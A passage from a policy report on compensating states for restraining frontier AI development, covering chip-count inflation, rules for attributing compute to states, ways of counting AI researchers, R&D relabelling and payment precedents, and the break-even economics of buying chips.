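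If payments depend on chip counts, the state has a reason to overstate its imports, the reverse of what happened at the Malaysian airport. It could import 1,000 ordinary servers and declare them as AI servers. Both types can have the same customs code, so the exporter's entry might differ from the state's only in value, and a false invoice would hide that difference. But the chip manufacturer would have no record of selling the AI chips that the state declared.

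A state could also import the same goods repeatedly. If 100 AI servers entered the country ten times in a year, customs would record 1,000 imported servers, or 20,000 H100e, though the state owned only 2,000 H100e. Subtracting exports would remove the repeat entries from the total, so the state would have to hide each departure, perhaps by declaring the servers as electric components as they left.

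Mirror statistics are good at revealing unrecorded exports, provided that the receiving country records what arrives. Two states that both wanted payments would have trouble cooperating on the scheme, because each would want to record its imports and hide its exports, and each one's import records would reveal the other's missing exports. A partner that wanted no payment could leave the arrivals out of its records. Serial numbers would still reveal the scheme, because the manufacturer sold each server only once.

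A state that inflates its imports by a smaller amount could escape notice, because records for honest trade between Taiwan and the United States differed by 3% to 13%. On $2 billion of imports, the state could add $60 million to $260 million within that range. At $20,000 per H100e, that is 3,000 to 13,000 H100e, worth $6 million to $26 million to the state. World sales are an even looser check. The countries' combined claims shouldn't exceed the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, but ChinaTalk puts the total at about 20 million H100e, so a 1% error would be four times State B's stock.

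Importing chips for later resale is the hardest of these methods to detect from trade data, because the customs entries are all accurate. The state buys real accelerators, counts them in its baseline and sells them once the payer has set its payment. Export licences may limit how many it can buy, but mirror statistics and the seller's records would show nothing wrong when the chips are counted. Evidence would appear only after the resale, as recorded exports, another country's imports or chips missing from the data centre.

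Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. The hardware included at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The missing chips may have gone to China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. A payer who relied on the import records would have credited Megaspeed with about 58% more chips than Nvidia catalogued.

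A single visit by the seller does not rule out smuggling either. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia required an inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

The payer could deduct chips that have left the country, whatever the state's motive for buying them, because they are no longer part of the option the state is giving up. A later sale doesn't prove that the state bought the chips to raise its payment. For example, Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators in Southeast Asia that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips after the United States tightened its rules in November 2026.

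China would have to declare smuggled chips to be paid for them, and the payment for 660,000 H100e would come to $1.3 billion at $2,000 each. The seller's records would probably place many of those chips in Malaysia or Singapore, so two governments could claim payment for the same hardware. If the United States were paying, it would also be compensating China for chips that American law had barred China from buying.

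## Which state a chip counts for

Two governments can claim the same chip even when nobody has smuggled it. A chip can be located in one state, belong to a company from another and run programs for a developer from a third. The payer therefore needs an attribution rule to decide which state's baseline the chip raises. A location rule credits the chip to the state where it is located, an ownership rule to the state whose company owns it, and a use rule to the state whose developers use it.

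### One cluster, three claims

Suppose an American cloud company owns a cluster of 50,000 H100e in the United Arab Emirates and rents all of it to an Indian AI developer. At the invented rate of $2,000 per H100e, the cluster adds $100 million to the restraint payment of whichever state it counts for.

| Rule | Who gets the $100 million | Evidence for the claim | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
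| Location | United Arab Emirates | Inspection of the data centre | Shipping the servers abroad |
| Ownership | United States | The company's accounts | A sale or a new parent company |
| Use | India | The rental contract | A new tenant |

If the agreement did not say which state a chip counts for, all three states could truthfully list the cluster, and the payer would owe $300 million. The inspections and chip tests described earlier would not catch this, because they show only that a chip exists and works. Comparing serial numbers would expose the overlap, but the Indian developer may not know them, since a cloud contract can promise an amount of computing without naming the machines.

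A rule can also leave the cluster out. If the payer counts chips by location and the Emirates haven't signed, nobody gets credit for the cluster, even though India has promised that its developer will stop training on it.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American share under an ownership rule would be higher still, because that figure leaves out smaller American companies such as CoreWeave. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

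According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and cloud companies owned virtually all of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives the 1.74 million figure from the 1.9 GW of capacity OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. Anthropic also rented chips, mainly from Amazon and Google.

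Since the companies renting out those chips are American, the ownership and use rules give the same result for OpenAI and Anthropic. But both companies reached the frontier on rented chips, so a country could have a valuable option even if its companies own almost no hardware.

According to Epoch AI, national AI projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips. A payer would still have to decide which state each company belongs to.

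### China's rented compute

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share. Its total of about 2.8 million H100e includes chips China has made, imported legally, smuggled and rented abroad. The 452,000 smuggled and roughly one million rented H100e are 52% of that total. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e and its figure for the other chips inside China, the share would be 58%.

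The attribution rule matters for rented chips but hardly affects smuggled ones, which are mostly in China and have Chinese owners and users. By ChinaTalk's figures, China's baseline would be 1.8 million H100e under a location rule and 2.8 million under a use rule, a difference of $2 billion at the invented rate.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are rough. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be adding more than 60% to China's own compute. ChinaTalk's figures imply an increase of about 55%. In October 2026 ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China's remote access would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the American restrictions of November.

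Many of these rentals were ordinary business. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, those chips would earn $75 million, which would go to Japan under a location rule and to China under a use rule. In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years, about as long as a restraint agreement might last.

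Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is a harder case. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The chips would count for the host countries under a location rule and for China under a use rule.

Under an ownership rule, the state a chip counts for depends on how far the payer traces its ownership. Going by Megaspeed's registration, its chips would count for Singapore. But Grunewald reports that New York Times journalists who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba had also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) maps the ownership structure behind the company, but a payer could not do that much work for every small cloud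 provider.

Even the number of chips to attribute is in dispute. The audit left about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips unaccounted for. Nvidia then visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of them. But of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told officials it had visited, two said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Even if the missing chips were in warehouses, a location rule that counts only installed chips would exclude them.

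### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American law generally allowed such rentals if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, changed that with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also needs one if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

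The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so a company can't avoid it by splitting one large training cluster into small sites on paper.

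The rule could give a payer better records of use than exist now. Data centres and exporters must check who their customers are and who owns or controls them, and licence applications would give BIS a list of the larger rentals. Exporters must also report certain shipments to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, requires applicants for some chip licences to list remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.

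But these records would lack most of the information a use rule needs. An Indian company's rental in the Emirates needs no licence under the remote-access rule, so BIS might never learn of it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, though the chips that run them may be able to do other work. The records would show who may use the chips, but not how many hours they ran or what they trained.

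To be paid for rented chips, China would have to name the data centres that serve its companies, and American officials could then check whether each one had a licence. Some Chinese tenants might prefer to give up the payment and keep using the chips.

American export law now uses all three kinds of attribution. Exports to the five countries above need a licence because of where the chips are going. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) restated an older test based on where the receiving company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The November rule adds a test based on the customer who uses the chips remotely. An export control can apply these tests together because a chip caught by any of them needs a licence, but a payment scheme that did the same would pay for one chip up to three times.

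### Which rule resists manipulation

An attribution rule should credit the state that gives up the ability to train a frontier model, and a state should not be able to cheaply change who gets the credit. The three rules perform very differently on these two tests.

Moving a cluster is expensive. At the ratio for Colossus 2, the example cluster needs about 43 MW, and at $12 million per megawatt a new hall for it would cost around $500 million, five times the payment. But a host country can raise its baseline by attracting chips that others own. If a $30 million tax break persuades an American company to build in the Emirates instead of Saudi Arabia, the Emirates gain a $100 million payment without buying any accelerators.

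Location is a weaker guide to what the state gives up. The host state may have no developer able to train a frontier model, and a foreign tenant may have reserved every chip for years. Location works better for chips inside China, because most of them have Chinese owners and users, so all three rules would credit them to China. But it leaves out the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad.

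Ownership is much easier to change. Forming a company can cost a few thousand dollars, and the servers don't have to move. Tracing ownership to the ultimate parent, as BIS does, defeats a simple shell company, but Megaspeed shows that the real owner can still be unclear. Joint ventures, outside investors and lenders with a claim on the chips cause further disputes. Epoch AI can assign such chips informally because it is describing the industry. A payer with $100 million at stake would need a legal definition, and the companies' lawyers would structure new deals around it.

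Ownership doesn't give a state full control either. The United States can tell an American company to stop renting out its chips in the Emirates, as it has shown with its export rules, but it can't keep those chips running if the Emirates cut the power.

A use rule comes closest to counting the compute that a country's developers can work with, provided that it counts the right users. Epoch AI says that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a rule that credited every bank and online shop that rents a GPU would again count compute that frontier developers can't work with. It is also unclear which chips to count as a frontier developer's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI says that its estimates for the two developers could change by around 10–25% depending on whether it includes this compute. A developer may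 be unable to switch those chips to research, which makes them poor evidence of its ability to train a new model.

A developer's nationality can also be disputed. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and uses chips that its American parent owns. Britain could call it a British user, while a test based on the ultimate parent would make it American. A test based on the researchers' nationalities would give yet another answer.

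The more serious weakness of a use rule is that contracts are easy to move. In 2024 renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour. A state that rented 50,000 of them for the week of the count would pay $16.8 million in rent and collect $100 million at $2,000 per H100e. If the payer averaged use over a full year, the rent would be $876 million and the state would lose money at that rate. At the later rate of $31,250, it would collect $1.56 billion and profit again. It could also recover much of the rent by subletting the chips during the year, and would still collect the payment unless the payer traced the contracts to the final user.

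Honest users also look for chips in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes how a Chinese developer looked for Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly to run its models. If it had signed a contract there, a rule that assigns chips to the user's state would have counted them for China, even though they stayed in Europe.

A tenant may also lose rented compute for reasons its government can't control. If the United States signed the agreement and barred American companies from renting out chips for frontier training, the Indian developer would lose its cluster whether or not India signed. India would then be asking for payment for compute it no longer had. Counting chips by location is safer, but the payer would still need to know who uses them to judge what each one is worth to the host.

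### Chips the host could not lawfully take

Under a location rule, the Emirates would receive $100 million for chips that belong to an American company. The Emirates could not just give them to an Emirati laboratory, because a state that takes foreign property normally owes compensation. At $25,000 per H100, that would be $1.25 billion, about the price of buying the same chips new. The Emirates would therefore give up little by promising not to take these chips if it could buy others elsewhere.

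The promise is worth more if export controls keep the state out of the market. That has been less likely for the Emirates since July 2026, when BIS moved them to a country group with more licence exceptions (BIS 2026). In Malaysia and the other four countries that need licences, the November rule also covers transfers within the country. The Malaysian government would need American permission to give an American company's chips to a national laboratory, and could expect to lose access to new chips if it did so without permission.

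A host state has power over the chips on its territory whatever the law says, because it controls the electricity and the roads, and its police can enter the building. A government that thought its security depended on frontier AI might accept the lawsuits and sanctions that would follow from seizing them. At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100e could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in two days, before the owner's government had time to do much. A run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly ten months on the same chips, long enough for the owner to withdraw technical support and for other states to respond.

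The host can also stop anyone else from training there, which may be what the payer most wants. This is a reason to pay the host for cooperating with inspectors, but it doesn't show that the host is giving up a programme of its own.

The host's fair share of the $100 million depends on what it could do without the others. Suppose frontier training on the cluster needs Emirati electricity, the American company's permission and the Indian developer's staff. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Here only the last to join adds anything, because the training can't happen until all three are present. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each state gets about $33 million.

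If the Emirates had an equally capable developer, the Indian developer would add nothing, and the Emirates and the United States would get $50 million each. The Emirates would deserve the full $100 million if they could also seize the chips and use them freely. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are in Abu Dhabi, but they can't measure how likely the Emirates are to seize them.

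## Counting researchers

Whoever controls the 50,000 H100e in Abu Dhabi still needs people who can train a frontier model on them. The chips are a weak option without such people, which is why two of the formulas above include T, the number of AI researchers. Researchers are harder to count than chips. Inspectors can identify a chip by the key inside it and measure how fast it runs, but employers choose their researchers' job titles, two people with the same title can differ enormously in ability, and either can leave the country in a day.

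### Who counts as a researcher

A broad definition of "researcher" covers everyone who publishes AI research. Digital Science, which compiles publication data, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news report *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026).

A narrower definition covers authors at a leading conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) uses NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Carnegie's analysts traced about 40% of those authors. They found that, of this group, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, but 57% had taken their first degree in China and 13% in the United States.

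The table applies those shares to all 25,677 authors. The last column shows what China would receive if it split a $10 billion pool with the United States under the square-root formula, with China holding 10% of the world's compute and the United States 72%.

| Who counts | China | United States | China's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors, by workplace | 10,500 | 8,700 | $2.9 billion |
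| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | $4.2 billion |
| NeurIPS authors, by first degree | 14,600 | 3,300 | $4.4 billion |
| Nobody (compute only) | – | – | $1.2 billion |

Depending on the definition used, China's total varies almost fivefold and the American total more than fourfold. That choice alone changes China's payment by $1.5 billion. Publication counts also differ on which country is ahead. In July 2025 a United Nations agency and the data company Dongbi published a study of a decade of AI papers, and TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) described China as still catching up. Digital Science puts China ahead by more than three to one.

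Most people who publish on AI have never trained anything close to a frontier model. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the hardware reported in 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper that year reported hardware with a peak of 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.3 H100e. About half of the 2025 papers omitted the model or number of their GPUs, and companies with large clusters may be the least willing to disclose them. Even so, a good paper that used one or two chips is poor evidence that its writer could run a training job on 50,000.

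The technical staff of frontier developers are much closer to the group the payer wants to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, where engineering includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Many of the engineers may never appear on a conference paper. The contributor lists that some developers publish with a new model might include them, but nobody checks those lists, and a developer could easily add names.

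Counting only frontier staff would also give most states a score of zero. That is right for a state that could never assemble a team, but too low for one that could hire 200 experienced people within a year. A definition based on degrees would count far too many people. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, and hardly any of those graduates can train a frontier model.

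### Where the numbers could come from

Publication databases are public and cover most countries in the same way. Their older entries are fairly trustworthy, because nobody wrote a paper in 2024 to raise a restraint payment. New entries would be less trustworthy, because papers could list people who hadn't worked on them. NeurIPS papers had an average of 4.4 authors in 2025, so one extra name on every paper would have raised the total author count by 23%. Reviewers limit how many papers a country can place at the conference, but they don't check who did the work.

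Counting publications also misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret. In Carnegie's ranking of institutions by AI talent, Google came first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Chinese universities have clearly grown stronger, but part of the change may be that American companies now publish less of their research. A state could then lose credit for its most capable researchers because they had moved to frontier work.

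Talent trackers such as Carnegie's add each author's education and employer to the publication record. The Carnegie series has used the same conference since 2019, so its results can be compared over time, though the 2025 edition has a much larger sample than earlier ones. The series has the same gaps as the publication data.

Profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn include engineers who never publish. But people write their own profiles, so a ministry could quickly raise the count by asking thousands of employees to change their job titles. Coverage is also uneven, especially for China, where LinkedIn closed its local service in 2023.

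Most rich countries run official R&D surveys that follow the OECD's Frascati Manual and count researchers in full-time equivalents. Someone who spends half the week teaching counts as half a researcher, an adjustment that isn't possible with publication data. However, the surveys generally sort researchers by industry or scientific field. Counting people who can train large models would require a new question, which would be asked by the same government that wanted the payment.

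Visa records come from the country that admits a researcher. The US Department of Labor, for example, publishes the employer, job title and wage in applications to hire foreign specialists. The applications leave out citizens and permanent residents, and an approved application doesn't prove that the person ever started work. The records are therefore more useful for checking a state's claims than for counting researchers. If a state claimed that its best researchers still worked at home, American visa records might show that some had left.

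Payroll records are the best of these sources for a count on a given day, because they tie a named person to an employer and a wage. An employer that invents an employee has to pay income tax on the invented salary, which deters a company but not a government that collects the tax itself. Inspectors would therefore have to interview some of the people on the list in person. If 5% of the names were false, 59 random interviews would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, just as with chips. But an interview is a weaker test than attestation, and if the interviewer recognised only half of the impostors, the same chance would require about 120 interviews.

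### Citizenship, training and workplace

Several countries could count Kaiming He, a co-author of one of the most cited papers in AI, as their own researcher. According to 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and wrote the paper at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He now has a permanent post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a second one at Google DeepMind. China could claim him because he trained there and the United States because he works there, and Britain might ask for a share because of his DeepMind post.

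Counting researchers by where they trained credits the state that paid for their education, which has little to do with what that state gives up by restraining its AI work. Among the authors the Carnegie Endowment traced, the United States employed 2,145 more than it had trained, and China employed 1,729 fewer than it had trained. Those who left China aren't available to a Chinese programme unless they come back.

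Most Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States stay there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still in the United States and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA. Few returned despite six years of worsening relations between the two countries, though a large enough offer or a war might bring more of them home.

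None of these trackers counts by citizenship. The Carnegie Endowment calls the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin", which is itself different from citizenship. Counting citizens would credit Chinese nationals at OpenAI to China rather than the United States, although they help build American models. A government could also easily inflate its count by naturalising foreign researchers by decree, without any of them moving.

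Counting researchers by where they work is the best guide to what a state could do soon. It has the same weakness as counting chips by location, since an American company's laboratory in Beijing or London would count for the host country. But if the host government took over the laboratory, the researchers could resign, while the chips would stay.

Figures for where researchers work also change quickly. In 2022, 46% of the authors in the Carnegie series worked in the United States and 27% in China. If the two countries had split a pool by headcount alone, the American share would have been 63% on the 2022 figures and 45% on the 2025 figures. Some of the difference may come from the larger sample, but the Carnegie Endowment also found that the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69%. A cut-off date in 2022 would have left out most of that shift.

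### Chinese firms that relabelled spending as R&D

The best evidence on how organisations respond when research activity earns them money comes from corporate tax. China's InnoCom programme lets qualifying firms pay 15% tax on profits instead of the standard 25%. To qualify under rules introduced in 2008, small firms had to spend at least 6% of their sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4% and large firms 3%.

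*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analysed tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many firms reported R&D spending right at the tax-cut threshold for their size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had separate tax breaks until 2008 and began to cluster at the 3% threshold only after losing them, which is good evidence that the tax cut caused the pattern.

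To find out how much of the extra R&D was real, the economists used a feature of Chinese accounting. Firms report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, along with items such as office equipment and business travel. If a firm relabels some of those items as R&D, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. The economists found such a fall at all three thresholds. For large firms, the fall was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

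They then built a model in which each firm chooses between doing more research and relabelling other costs, and fitted it to the data for large firms. On average, 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The median firm that took part also increased its real research by 16.4%. Some firms may have cut their other costs rather than relabelled them, but assuming that real cuts explained a quarter of the fall in these costs made little difference to the other estimates.

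If State B relabelled at the same rate, it would count 479 programmers and lecturers as researchers and report 1,979 researchers instead of 1,500. Under the square-root formula, its share of the $10 billion pool would rise from 16.0% to 17.9%, a gain of $195 million. Under the scarcer-input formula, State B would gain nothing because it is short of chips, but State A, which is short of researchers, could gain up to $208 million by relabelling 1,000 people.

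A government might relabel more than these firms did. Chinese tax officials could compare a firm's purchases with its suppliers' invoices, which made it hard to invent expenses, but there are no such invoices for checking job titles. InnoCom requires that at least 10% of a firm's staff work in R&D, and Chen and colleagues note that tax authorities have trouble verifying this. The Chinese treasury also lost money whenever a firm cheated, while a state that receives a restraint payment would gain when its employers exaggerated. On the other hand, a firm just short of an InnoCom threshold could get a large tax cut by exaggerating slightly, and a payment that rises gradually with each researcher offers less for the same exaggeration.

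Their simulations suggest that when relabelling is common, a threshold can work better than a credit for every firm because auditors have fewer firms to watch. A payer could similarly count only staff at laboratories with access to a large cluster, which might leave ten employers to audit instead of every university and software company in the country.

### Paying former weapons scientists

Restraint payments to scientists have a direct precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to other countries. In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, a programme to supplement their salaries in return for civilian work. By April 2007 the department reported having paid more than 16,770 people.

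The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined that number in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). It found complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 3,472 (54%) had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received about $10.1 million (40%) of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. The records also included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

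Most of these scientists had truthfully stated on their payment forms that they had no weapons background, but the department paid them anyway and counted them towards its total. A payer can therefore end up with an inflated headcount even if nobody lies, because its own officials want to show results. For AI restraint, those officials might be diplomats who need a state to sign and have little reason to question its list of researchers.

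The 54% may be somewhat too high. Officials at one American laboratory told GAO that participants in their project had been ordered not to discuss weapons work. GAO was unconvinced, because payment records showed that the project's scientists had been free to declare it. Secrecy still hampered the checks. The Russian government refused to supply résumés, and several laboratory officials said Russian law barred them from asking about people's backgrounds. States may be just as unwilling to hand over a list of their best AI researchers, which would be very useful to foreign recruiters and spies.

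On paper the department had up to ten stages of review, but officials usually checked only the key scientists and a few of their colleagues. Project staff also changed after approval. One project proposed 27 people and paid 152, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had reviewed the additions. Another project paid 24 people after reviewers had approved 18, and only five of the 24 were on the original list. A payer who approved a state's list of researchers at signing would face the same problem at the next count.

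Officials at ten of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that the auditors interviewed said the money also helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A state could likewise increase its restraint payment by hiring real researchers, and the profit could be large. At an assumed $150,000 each, State B could hire 479 researchers for the year of the count for $72 million and collect the same $195 million. It would also end up with a stronger AI workforce than it had before the payments began.

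### When AI does much of the research

A headcount measures research capacity only if people do the research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. The company estimated that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

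IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated the AI's role on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. People and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it ran entirely without people.

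A company's estimate may well be too high if its model assesses its own contribution, and leading 26% of the work doesn't mean replacing 26% of the staff. But the change within six months is large even if the 26% figure is off by half. A restraint payment might run for five years, and a count of researchers taken on the first day could lose much of its meaning within a year.

AI research agents run on chips, so a state with more compute can run more of them. Suppose each state devotes a tenth of its compute to AI agents, and each H100e used this way does the work of 0.1 researchers. State A gains the equivalent of 5,000 researchers, State B 500 and State C 20. The second row of the table shows the results under the square-root formula when these are added to the human researchers, and the third row shows the results if the agents are ten times as productive.

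| Work done per H100e of agents | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 researchers | 86.1% | 12.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 researcher | 89.6% | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| Pool by compute alone | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% |

As AI agents do more of the work, total research labour becomes nearly proportional to compute. The square-root formula then turns into the compute-only one, because the square root of C × C is C, and the human headcount stops mattering. The scarcer-input formula changes even sooner. If agents let one researcher direct 125 H100e instead of 100, State A is no longer short of people, and chips alone determine all three states' payments.

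How much weight researchers should have in the meantime is in dispute. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, challenges Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, ten times the roughly fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood guesses that a gain of about fivefold would be enough. If progress rises with labour raised to a fixed power, a 40-fold requirement implies a power of 0.19 and a fivefold one implies 0.43. In the formula with weights, Anthropic's view would give researchers a weight of about 0.2, and Redwood's would give them almost as much weight as compute. The comparison is loose, because making each person faster is not the same as hiring more people.

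Each person who remains may also become more valuable. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. It also reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In a company like the one in the scenario, 100 people with good judgement would be worth more than 1,000 without it, but a headcount would rank the larger group higher.

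A state also needs a model good enough to do the work before it can run AI researchers. If State A rents that model from an American company, the company or the US government can withdraw it, leaving State A with its 4,000 people and whatever it can get from open-weight models. Two states with equal numbers of chips and researchers could have very different options, depending on whose model their AI researchers run on.

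## When buying chips for the payment would pay

As AI agents take over research, a state's payment depends more on its chips than on its researchers, so the state could raise its payment most directly by buying more chips. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because the chips are real. Whether a state would do this depends on how much of the chips' price it could recover from sources other than the payment.

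### The break-even payment

Suppose one more H100e costs a state K, and the state recovers R by using the chip and later selling it. R is a present value, which counts later income at a discount because the state pays interest while it waits. If the chip adds r to each of N annual payments and the interest rate is i, buying it is profitable when:

r × [1 − (1 + i)<sup>−N</sup>] / i > K − R

With five payments at 5% interest, the first a year after the purchase, the left side comes to 4.33 times r.

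If a chip costs $20,000 and the state recovers $12,000 of that, its net cost is $8,000, and the state breaks even at a payment of about $1,850 a year ($8,000 divided by 4.33). If the chip has to stand idle and the state can't resell it, the net cost is the full $20,000 and the break-even payment is about $4,600 a year.

The rate of $2,000 per H100e in the earlier examples covers the whole term. Over five years that is $400 a year, worth about $1,730 on the day of purchase, or a 9% discount on a $20,000 chip. That discount would change the decision to buy only for a state that already expected to recover at least $18,270 of the price. The rate of $31,250, which the earlier example reached after three years, comes to $6,250 a year, enough for a state to profit from buying chips even if it never ran them.

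Borrowing at 10% interest raises the break-even payment only from $1,850 to $2,110 a year. Distrust of the payer matters more. Ecuador's donors delivered far less than half of what they promised, and a state that expected to receive even half would need a promise of $3,700 a year to break even.

### Chip prices, rents and depreciation

The price of an H100e depends heavily on which chip the state buys. These figures come from the chip-sales data that Epoch AI published in January 2026:

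| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |

A state that wanted only a higher count would buy AMD's chip, which costs less than 40% as much per H100e as the H100. Prices may have risen since January. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from the GPU rental company Spheron, puts an H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000 in July.

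These prices also leave out servers, networking and buildings. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt and the Colossus 2 ratio together imply that an H100e in a new data centre costs about $32,300, of which $22,100 is for servers and networking, including the chips. The $20,000 in the first example is therefore about right for a state with an empty data hall and spare power, but too low for one that has to build.

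Rents for the H100 fell for more than two years and then recovered. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price hit a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Later figures are higher but less comparable. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. A payer who estimated a state's rental income from advertised prices would probably overestimate it.

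People disagree about how quickly the chips lose value. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the big cloud companies write off their GPUs over five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry expects them to be obsolete in two or three. He estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

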